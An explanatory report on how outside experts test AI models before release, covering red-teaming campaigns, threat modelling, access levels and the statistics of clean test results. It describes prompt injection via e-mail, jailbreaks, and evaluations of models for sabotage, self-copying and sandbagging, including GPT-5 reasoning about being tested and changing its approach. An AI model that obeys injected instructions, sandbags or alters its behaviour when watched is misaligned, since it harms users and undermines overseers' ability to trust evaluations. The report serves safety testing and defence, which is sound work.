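# Outside Security Experts in the Pre-Release Testing of AI Products: What They Do and How Far It Reduces Risk

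## What outside security testing before release is, and what it is meant to prevent

Outside security testing before release means that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system lets people it does not employ attack, measure and review the system before the public can use it. The testers may be individual contractors, security firms, non-profit organisations or government institutes. They may test the model alone, which is the trained program that turns an input such as a typed question into an output, or the finished product, which adds an interface, user accounts, filters and connections to other software.

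Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into software or a network within an agreed scope. Threat modelling, usually done earlier and on paper, means working out who might attack or misuse a system, what they want, how they could get it and what harm would follow. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

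AI companies use "red teaming" loosely. *What Is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, extends the term from imitating a realistic attack to probing a model for harmful abilities and outputs. Under this definition, an expert who questions a chatbot about chemistry and grades the answers is also red teaming. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on tests and safeguards it published with the model in 2023, that the term can give "false assurances", and promises clearer terms. The worry is reasonable, because a company that says it has "red-teamed" a model may mean a two-month search through source code or ten hours of asking questions.

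### Two kinds of risk

Testers look for two kinds of problems. The first is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the system to do harm. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot to write an e-mail that tricks a company's staff into giving up a password. One of the outside experts on GPT-4 tried this, and OpenAI reported that the model drafted realistic targeted e-mails once the tester supplied background on the victims. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards: they train the model to refuse, run separate programs called classifiers that flag harmful requests or answers, and ban accounts. An input that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

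The other is a product vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker harm the people who use or operate the product. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows the instructions and forwards her private correspondence. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in the phishing case, so the remedy is different. Banning her account would make no sense, but limiting what the assistant may do without asking her might help.

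A good result on one risk is therefore weak evidence about the other. A product can leak its users' data even if its model refuses every criminal request. The risk of misuse also depends on what the model can do, which testers measure separately in a capability evaluation. Cybersecurity experts whom OpenAI contracted to test GPT-4 found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but did poorly at building working attacks on them. Jailbreaking GPT-4 therefore gave a skilled intruder rather little help, though the same jailbreak could help a great deal on a stronger model.

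### From war games to GPT-4

The name "red team" goes back to the early 1960s, when American military planners and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulated conflicts in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the colours for exercises in which a red team breaks into an organisation's network and a blue team defends it.

Software companies were slower to bring in outsiders before a product was finished. Microsoft took a prominent first step in 2005 with BlueHat, a conference on its own campus where outside researchers broke into company products in front of the staff, as eWeek's *Microsoft Consults Ethical Hackers at Blue Hat* (2005) reported. BlueHat was mainly for teaching, and Cushman (2005), in *BlueHat v.2*, counted more than 1,280 engineers and 70 executives at the second conference.

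Testing proper began with Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. In August 2006, before its release, the company gave a test version to about 3,000 security professionals at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Invites Hackers to Test Vista* (2006). *Microsoft Takes LSD to Test Vista Security* (Naraine, 2006) reported that a smaller group of about 20 well-known researchers received the full source code, the specifications and Microsoft's own threat models, and that the penetration testers spent between a week and two months on their targets. The US National Security Agency also sent a red team and a blue team, according to IT Pro's *Spooks help out on Vista security*. All of this testing looked for vulnerabilities in the product, not for ways the product could help criminals.

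That question became more prominent with AI models. OpenAI began using outside red teams with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and in August of that year it started recruiting experts to test GPT-4. Murgia's (2023) Financial Times article, *OpenAI's red team*, put the number of experts at 50, while the Frontier Model Forum put it at 41. Both figures come from the GPT-4 system card, where OpenAI wrote that it had engaged "more than 50 experts" and thanked 41 of them by name.

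The 50 experts came from thirteen fields, ranging from nuclear risk to education, and security was only one of them. Murgia found that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, mostly at about $100 an hour. That comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours across all thirteen fields, or at most about one employee's working year. Later exercises were larger. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages.

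### Why companies look outside

The most obvious reason to use outside testers is that they have expertise the developer lacks. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor who helped test GPT-4, got the model to propose a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and, with added software tools, to find a place that could make it. A software engineer could have asked the same questions but would have had trouble telling a dangerous answer from one that merely sounded plausible.

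Outside testers can be useful even when a company has its own experts. People who built a system share assumptions about how others will use it. Naraine reported that when Microsoft presented a sample of the Vista results, one of its managers listed "failure of imagination" among the review's findings. An outsider may also have a motive that an employee lacks. Jon Callas, then chief technology officer of the encryption company PGP, told Redmond Channel Partner that Microsoft was approaching people who disliked it and had "the incentive to find the things that are wrong".

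Outside testing is also meant to provide an independent assessment, which a company hopes will earn public trust. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) lists this among the purposes of outside testing because it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Independent assessment matters more when a company publishes little. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing both competition and safety, so readers had few other ways to check its account.

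Outside testers are only partly independent, though. OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers, paid many of them and decided which versions they saw. It acknowledged that its choice favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and also favoured the kinds of risk that academics and AI firms were already thinking about. Outside testing can also improve a company's reputation whether or not anyone finds a flaw, so trust can grow without the product becoming safer. Microsoft went to Black Hat partly to persuade critics that it had changed after years of embarrassing security failures.

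### The chain from a test to less harm

A test reduces risk only if five things happen in turn: someone finds a flaw, they report it to people who can act on it, the developer fixes it before launch, the fix holds, and attackers do not simply switch to another flaw or another model. Each of these steps has failed in practice or clearly could.

Whether testers find a problem depends on their skill, time and access, and there are statistical limits on what a test that finds no problems can prove. Testers can also miss problems if the version they test differs from the one released. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, but it never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which had improved in some of the relevant abilities.

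Reporting flaws to a vendor depends on trust. In 2003 Last Stage of Delirium, a group of four Polish researchers, discovered the Windows flaw that the Blaster worm later exploited. They doubted that Microsoft would deal with such problems properly, and Naraine wrote that they "had to be coaxed into sharing their findings". Three years later Microsoft was paying the same group to attack Vista.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers found a class of requests that got past DALL-E 2's defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system. The record for GPT-4 is more mixed. Security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months of testing. Yet OpenAI released the model knowing that some jailbreaks still worked, and it printed examples in the system card.

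Testers need to retest a model to check whether a fix works. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for hateful and violent content, told the news site Sifted that he would report harmful outputs, OpenAI would deal with them, and he would try again. His retesting covered only the versions he saw, and developers keep changing models after launch. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from a single exercise may no longer describe the updated system.

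The last step differs most between the two risks. An attacker who wants to rob the users of one particular product needs a flaw in that product, so fixing the easiest one to exploit may force him to work harder. Someone who wants help with a phishing campaign can get it from any capable model, or do without. Closing a jailbreak in one chatbot therefore achieves less if a rival's chatbot will do the same job. The GPT-4 testers allowed for such alternatives by comparing the model with existing tools and, for weapons information, with ordinary search engines.

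Because the steps follow one another, their chances multiply. The probability that testing averts the harm from a given flaw is

P(found) × P(reported) × P(fixed) × P(fix holds) × P(attackers find no substitute),

where each term assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If every term were 0.8, an invented figure, the product would be about 0.33. Replacing the testers with perfect ones, who find everything, would raise it only to 0.41. The formula leaves some benefits out. OpenAI has turned testers' discoveries into automated checks that it can run on later models, so one finding may help more than once. It leaves out harms too, such as a tester's new jailbreak leaking to people who want to use it.

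No single kind of evidence covers every step from finding a flaw to preventing harm. Statistics, experiments and contests help to show how well testers find flaws and how long a safeguard holds under set conditions. Case reports usually document a flaw, a report and a repair, but seldom what attackers did next. Contracts and interviews with testers help to show whether testers can report freely and whether anybody must act on their findings. Programmes that give defenders early access to a model offer evidence on whether they can repair their own systems before attackers have an equal tool. Records of flaws and misuse after release are the most direct evidence of harm, though they rarely show which test prevented what. Break-ins caused by the testing itself count against its benefits.

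### The missing comparison

Outside testing reduces risk if a product causes less harm than it would have if the company had released it at the same time without consulting outsiders. Only one of these releases ever happens, because the product launches once, either with outside testing or without it. Employees would still have looked for flaws without the outsiders and might have caught the same ones. The outsiders' contribution is therefore the difference between what they and the staff achieve together and what the staff would have achieved alone.

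Windows Vista shows how hard that difference is to measure. In *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, Wilson reported for Microsoft that the company had fixed 36 vulnerabilities in Vista's first year and left 30 unfixed, compared with 68 and 54 in the first year of its predecessor, Windows XP. The total number of known flaws therefore fell by almost half, from 122 to 66. Wilson credited the defences built into Vista and Microsoft's new development process, which set security requirements for every stage of writing software. Outside testing was only one part of this overhaul, and its contribution can't be determined from these totals.

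These figures may not even measure safety. A McAfee researcher told SC Magazine that far fewer people had adopted Vista than XP over the same period, so criminals had little reason to attack it. An executive at a patch-management firm objected that the result depended on the definition of a vulnerability. The magazine's own figure for flaws fixed in XP was 65 rather than 68. Wilson also cited 60 per cent fewer malware infections on Vista than on an updated XP in the first half of 2007. Infections are a closer measure of real harm, but the two systems still had different users.

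The figures for GPT-4 have the same weakness. OpenAI reported that the model was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models and combines the effects of all of OpenAI's safety work. Comparing the launch version of GPT-4 with an early version of the same model is better, because it comes closer to isolating the effect of the safeguards. It still does not show which safeguards OpenAI would have built without the outside experts.

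Bing Chat was the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 50 people from across the company red-teamed it before release, but outside specialists in national security were consulted only on the underlying model. Soon after launch it produced abusive replies, and Microsoft had to restrict how much people could chat with it. More outside testers might not have prevented this. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against launching too early. If that is right, Microsoft had outside advice and did not take it.

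## The forms the work takes, from threat modelling to advisory review

Outside specialists do several different jobs for AI developers, and only some of these jobs involve attacking a system. The best documented is the red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's name for an exercise that tests one system or one kind of risk within a set scope. The procedure that Ahmad and colleagues describe begins before any tester uses the model.

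### Deciding what to look for

A campaign starts with threat modelling. OpenAI's staff consider early test results, where they expect the new model to be more capable, past trouble with the company's content rules, and how people will probably use the product. For each area they try to write down the risk, who would cause it and whom it would harm. In cybersecurity they might ask whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, or lets less skilled people do it. Staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside testers then narrow or widen the list.

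Microsoft has published a scheme for writing such a threat model down. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, divide each attack into a system, an actor, the techniques the actor uses, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. They illustrate it with an assistant that summarises e-mail:

| Part | In the e-mail example |
|---|---|
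| System | An assistant, built on a language model, that reads and summarises a user's messages |
| Actor | A scammer who can send the user an e-mail |
| Technique | Prompt injection: hidden instructions in the e-mail make the assistant display a malicious link |
| Weakness | Language models often fail to tell their operator's instructions from the text they are processing |
| Impact | If the user clicks the link, the scammer may steal data or install malware |

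Each row suggests a different defence. The product team could screen incoming messages for hidden instructions, train the model to give its operator's instructions priority, or keep links out of summaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that good protection needs changes to both the model and the surrounding system, and that even these will only reduce the risk. They also think a developer must assume that a model reading untrusted text could produce any output, which is a further reason to limit what the assistant may do.

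Microsoft's testers start at the bottom of the scheme, choosing an impact worth worrying about and then looking for routes to it. This makes them more likely to find problems that matter outside the laboratory. They also skip attacks that cannot work because the system is too limited. A small model that cannot read encoded text, for instance, will not follow encoded instructions. The actor need not be hostile. The team has played users in distress who turn to a chatbot for help, because a product can harm people who never tried to misuse it.

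These testers are Microsoft employees, not outsiders, though they call in specialists to judge answers on subjects such as medicine. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams. This division is even stricter for outsiders, who cannot change the code.

Threat modelling can influence a product's defences before anyone finds a flaw. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, in July 2025. Its system card describes how outside biosecurity experts helped OpenAI map the steps a person would need to take to make a biological weapon, and identify those that are both unavoidable and easier with AI. The map suggested that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. That gave OpenAI a good reason to scan conversations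 and ban accounts as well as train the model to refuse, because such an attacker would leave a lot of evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that this reasoning depends on assumptions about attackers' resources and persistence, and someone who needed only one answer would leave much less evidence.

### Running the campaign

OpenAI chooses testers to suit its questions. For GPT-4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it cared more about disinformation and biased pictures. It may also vary the testers' age, gender, location and languages. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on the model, an average of about 12 hours each. One of the campaigns, on violent attack planning, had 25 testers with backgrounds in defence,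 intelligence, law enforcement or security.

The company then decides which version of the model to hand over. An early version leaves more time to fix problems than a late one, but it is less like what the public will get, and later training may make the findings obsolete.

Testers may work through the product's ordinary user interface, a feedback platform, or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The ordinary interface is closest to real use, while an API is better for running many attempts. A feedback platform can display several answers side by side. In the campaign on violent attacks, testers compared answers from GPT-5 and an earlier model, o3, and rated which was safer without knowing which model had written each. A blind comparison like this can show that a new model is safer than an old one, but not that either is safe enough.

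OpenAI's instructions to testers describe the model, its known limits, any safeguards and the risks the company most wants tested. They leave testers free to explore when the aim is to discover unfamiliar risks, but may specify a threat model and a fixed format for results when the aim is to test a known risk.

Testers usually record their findings in a set format that includes the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, with the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. Ahmad and colleagues expect these records to become harder to keep as products hold longer conversations and use other software, because a single prompt and answer no longer captures what happened.

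After the campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether each example breaks an existing content rule. If no rule covers it, they must decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. If testers and the company disagree about what counts as harmful, the company decides under this procedure. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. In response, OpenAI built a safeguard and a test that detects any departure from the preset voices.

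The last step is to turn findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, testers had found gaps in the defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of theirs. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model that can refuse or reword what the user typed, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that model had handled each prompt properly. Such a test is easy to run again on later versions, which helps to show whether a fix still works. However, it is likely to miss problems very different from those people found, and its results are wrong wherever the classifier misjudges a response.

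Automation can also supply the attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated methods easily produce many attacks but have tended to repeat known strategies or find new ones that do not work. OpenAI was training models to produce more varied attacks and expected to keep using people as well.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the method. Findings go out of date, jailbreaks may leak, and smaller organisations may be unable to afford red teaming. Reading harmful material can distress testers, especially those from marginalised groups, and early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that red teaming should go together with risk thresholds set by outsiders and accountability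 for the risks testers discover. The need for these additions may be the most important limit, because nothing in the steps above would oblige OpenAI to delay a launch.

### Other kinds of outside work

Companies also use outside experts for work that differs from a red-teaming campaign in what the experts are given and what they deliver. The last column of the table refers to the chain from finding a flaw to preventing harm.

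| Form | What outsiders receive | What they give back | Usual timing | Contribution to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Plans, expected uses, early results | Likely attackers, routes and harms | Before testing starts | Directs the search for flaws |
| Red-teaming campaign | A version of the model or product, with instructions | Recorded attacks with severity ratings | During development, up to launch | Finding and reporting |
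| Penetration test | The nearly finished product and an agreed scope | Flaws that staff can reproduce | Shortly before launch | Finding and reporting |
| Capability evaluation | The model, ideally without refusals | An estimate of what it can do | Late in development | Shows how much harm is at stake |
| Methods review | The developer's test plans and results | Recommendations | While the developer can still repeat its tests | Improves the developer's own search |
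| Expert probing | Often a helpful-only model, with a survey | Scores and written judgements | Before the decision to launch | Shows how much harm is at stake |
| Repeated feedback | Successive versions of a safeguard | Findings on each version | Over weeks or months | Checks that fixes hold |
| Bug bounty | The product and the rules for rewards | Working jailbreaks or vulnerabilities | Mostly after launch | Finds what earlier tests missed |
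| Advisory group | Questions from the company | Advice | Continuous | Helps decide what to fix |

None of these does much about the last link, attackers' ability to find a substitute.

A penetration test examines the whole product, including the model, its safeguards and its connections to other services. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks trying prompt injections against ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to other services, and OpenAI made some repairs before launch. These tests can also uncover flaws that have little to do with AI. Microsoft's internal team found one that questioning the model alone would probably have missed. An AI video service relied on an outdated component through which an attacker might reach the company's internal systems.

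Capability evaluations measure what a model can do rather than find flaws to patch, and a developer can use the results to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. The security firm Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 a set of hacking challenges that each required it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. Governments also run these evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, described an early case in which the institutes now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before release.

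Testing just before launch can be too late for some risks. METR, a research non-profit, evaluated whether GPT-5 might sabotage AI research or copy itself without permission, and thought both unlikely. It noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can be stolen or cause trouble inside the company before the public uses it.

Reviewing the developer's methods makes sense when outsiders cannot repeat the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment for this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its procedure and results with reviewers. It changed the retraining process in response,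 and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Such a record is rare, and it lets readers see what the outsiders changed. Reviewers still depend on what the developer shows them and may not notice a danger that it never measured.

Government bodies are also helping to develop testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that the company and CAISI would develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. If several companies adopted them, their results would be easier to compare.

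In structured expert probing, a less familiar method, specialists judge how useful a model would be for a dangerous task. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours trying potentially dangerous biological tasks with a helpful-only version, meaning one trained to answer every request. They then filled in a survey on how well the agent had done, how much it would help people with different levels of skill, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. For GPT-5, experts invented their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a specialist like themselves compared with a novice.

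An average from seven people is not very precise, and experts have to guess how much a novice would gain. Their explanations are probably more useful than their scores. The experts on ChatGPT Agent judged that its mistakes could set a partly trained person back by months, and that beginners would still need practical laboratory skills. A multiple-choice test of the model's knowledge would not have shown this. OpenAI considered the results of both exercises when it decided to release the products.

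Most of these exercises happen once, but some safeguards need several rounds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the government testers during critical phases. The company found that testers who had time to learn a system well found more complex flaws than a single evaluation would. In a separate project, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list for recognising dangerous questions about nuclear technology. Anthropic built a classifier from the list, ran it on hundreds of artificial prompts and sent the results to the agency, which confirmed that the scores were correct. The project let Anthropic use expertise that is largely secret. But because Anthropic generated the test prompts itself, the results do not show how well the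 classifier would detect a question that someone had tried hard to disguise.

Feedback from early customers is weaker evidence of security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected comments from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model in April 2026. People who use a model for their own work may notice problems, but few of them are trying to break it.

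Bug bounties reward people for reporting flaws. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI let selected researchers look for a single jailbreak that would work across a series of biological questions. A special team reproduces each reported jailbreak, checks that the automatic defences missed it, repairs them and updates the company's tests. Anthropic runs bounties through the platform HackerOne, both for flaws in its classifiers and for ordinary security vulnerabilities. A bounty can attract more people than a company could hire, but participants choose where to look, so some parts of the product may get no attention.

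Standing advisory groups do the work least like testing. OpenAI consults a network of physicians and a council on well-being, and ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported the company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council to advise on security. Such a group can question a company's priorities over several launches, which a tester with a two-week assignment cannot easily do. However, its members offer opinions rather than report flaws that others can reproduce, so outsiders will often be unable to tell whether the company followed their advice.

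### How much testers can see

The findings also depend on how much the developer reveals. At the lowest level, testers use the finished product as any customer would, with all its filters and the threat of a ban. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released product fully represents the defences that real attackers face. But a tester whose attack fails may not know which defence stopped it, or whether the model could have done the task at all.

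A helpful-only model, which answers requests the released version would refuse, lets testers tell refusal from inability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that GPT-5 with its safeguards on refused every prompt in tests involving longer tasks, while the helpful-only version did substantially better on those tests than experienced people. A tester who had seen only the refusals could easily have concluded that the model was incapable. An early version that has not yet had safety training is not a good substitute. It usually lacks other training too, which makes it less useful, so testing it may understate what the finished model can do.

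Some testers may also read the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. This helps them notice sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse because it has recognised a test. METR's staff found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and even changed its approach, which they could not have learned from scores alone, but they saw no clear evidence of sandbagging.

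In the deepest form of testing, testers examine the safeguards themselves. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic let government testers see classifier scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.5, and a tester's change to an attack lowers the attack's score from 0.9 to 0.6. An ordinary customer would see the same refusal twice, but the tester learns the change helped. UK AISI said its evaluations had benefited from this kind of access.

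A flaw found through deep access may be hard for a real attacker to discover. UK AISI found one jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's defences, and OpenAI began to patch it. The company argued that anybody developing the same attack as an ordinary user would have set off many warnings and eventually lost the account. That is plausible, so the finding proves that a flaw existed but doesn't show how likely a real attacker was to discover it. The flaw was still worth fixing, because OpenAI's own threat model includes attackers who spread their activity over several accounts, and others can copy a jailbreak once somebody has found it.

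Deeper access also creates a risk, because criminals who stole a helpful-only model could get the same answers from it as testers do. Anthropic protects its models with two-party controls and checks on each user. Outside evaluators use the model through an API instead of receiving a copy, and in eligible cases Anthropic does not store what they send.

### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) combines academic research with direct testing. Siva Kumar (2026), a member of the company's AI Red Team, announced it on 27 July in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argued that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical specialities that testing now requires.

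The alliance has two parts. Through the first, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some study how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The gifts seem to be small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the University of Washington's share as $25,000, and NYU (2026) reported the same amount for its Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term effects of highly capable systems. If every laboratory received that much, the total would be $450,000.

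Because the gifts are unrestricted, the researchers can pursue questions that might embarrass Microsoft and owe it no particular results. For the same reason, Microsoft does not get a product test in return. The funding may lead to better methods and more people who know how to use them, but any effect on a particular launch will be indirect.

The second part is closer to the work described above. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join its red-teaming operations when a test needs their speciality. They could help its staff find flaws they would otherwise miss, such as harmful answers in a language none of the staff speaks. Siva Kumar did not say how many specialists would take part, which products they would test or whether they would get access before launch.

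## What a test can prove: the statistics of finding and not finding flaws

Suppose a team sends 3,000 attacks to a new model before launch and none of them succeeds. The true success rate may be zero, or it may be too low to show up in 3,000 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n failed attempts, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

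For 3,000 attempts the limit is 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million similar attempts after launch would produce about 1,000 successes. To lower the limit to one success in a million, the team would need three million attempts without a success.

The 1,000 successes are an upper limit, and the real number may be far smaller. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that no patient had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

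### How much a clean result should change one's mind

A developer deciding whether to launch has to choose between two hypotheses: that the model is acceptably safe, and that it is too dangerous to release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result favours one over the other. The measure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers at rate p_u and an acceptable one at rate p_s, the ratio after n clean attempts is

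Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is dangerous are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 is no evidence, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If the dangerous model has a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and the acceptable one 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77. The dangerous model would pass the test 59 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should, after a pass, think there is a 44 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, only slightly less than the 50 per cent they started with.

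The same 520 prompts are much more useful for common harms. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person should go from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. Kaur calculates how many clean attempts each degree of conviction requires when the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the dangerous one:

| Effect on the odds that the model is dangerous | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
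|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How sure a regulator needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. One who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay needs the test sizes in the bottom row. Most public test sets are too small for that except at the highest rate, since the largest of the eight that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

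The table also implies a boundary. If a developer can afford at most N independent attempts and wants the odds multiplied by τ or less, a clean result can achieve this only for harm rates above about

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous one. With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.0014 per cent, or one harmful answer in about 72,000 attempts. For a rarer harm, 100,000 clean attempts would not even halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger test sets for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

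This boundary depends on the number of attempts and how they are scored. Kaur assumes that 100,000 attempts are feasible, and a company that could run ten million independent attempts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. If the judges count partial help with a weapon as a failure, failures become more common and a smaller test may be enough. Nobody has good figures for how often models would give truly dangerous help, so it is unclear which real harms lie below the boundary, and Kaur does not claim that any particular one does.

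Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If the old model's harm rate is 1 per cent and the new model's is half that, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts each, the chance is only 23 per cent. A company that reports a safer model based on a few hundred prompts may well be right, but a test that small would probably miss an improvement of this size.

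One harmful answer that others can reproduce proves that the model can give it, a possibility that no number of clean attempts can rule out. But a single failure can be reassuring about how often the model fails. A model with a 1 per cent harm rate should fail about five times in 520 attempts, so failing only once is evidence that the model's rate is lower.

### Better tests instead of bigger ones

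The harm rate in these formulas depends on both the attacks and the model. A list of blunt requests might get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, while a skilled team might get one from the same model within a day. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a given procedure breaks a dangerous system, and q₀, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one.

Suppose a red team would break 90 per cent of dangerous systems but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it attacks a new system and cannot break it, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That result is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, from a test set on which the dangerous model fails once in a thousand prompts. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why a company might do better to hire a stronger team than to write more prompts.

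A team that breaks nearly everything is less useful than it seems. If it would break 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure to break a system gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.67. This is a practical problem, because the best teams do break nearly everything. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a harmful field, in every system it has tested. The time the institute needed to break a system is therefore better evidence of how that system compares with its rivals than the fact that it succeeded.

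To use Kaur's formula, a company has to know how good its testers are. It can measure this by giving them a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often they bring it out. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the testers' success rate. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar method for software, in which a company plants flaws in its own code. If testers find six of ten planted flaws, they probably find about 60 per cent of the real ones, as long as the real ones are equally hard to find. The reference model is a less reliable check if the real model is sandbagging, because testers may succeed with the first and fail with the second. It is harder still to measure how often testers would break an acceptable system, because somebody must first establish that a system is acceptable.

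Developers can also learn more from a limited number of attempts by recording how close each one came to success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful output. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from 30 per cent of a collection of 309 queries, with 25 paraphrases of each, reliably forecast the worst risks in the rest. Both methods assume that later queries will resemble the ones tested, which is reasonable for ordinary users but doubtful for attackers.

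### When attempts are not independent

The rule of three applies to attempts drawn independently from the same pool. Attempts in real test sets are seldom independent, because testers write many versions of the same request. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 variants, and results within a group have a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of attempts by 3.4, leaving the equivalent of about 880 independent attempts. The upper limit then rises from 1,000 successes in a million to about 3,400. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

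Companies often publish too little for readers to calculate how often a model responds harmfully. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That is the number that matters after launch, because users receive individual responses.

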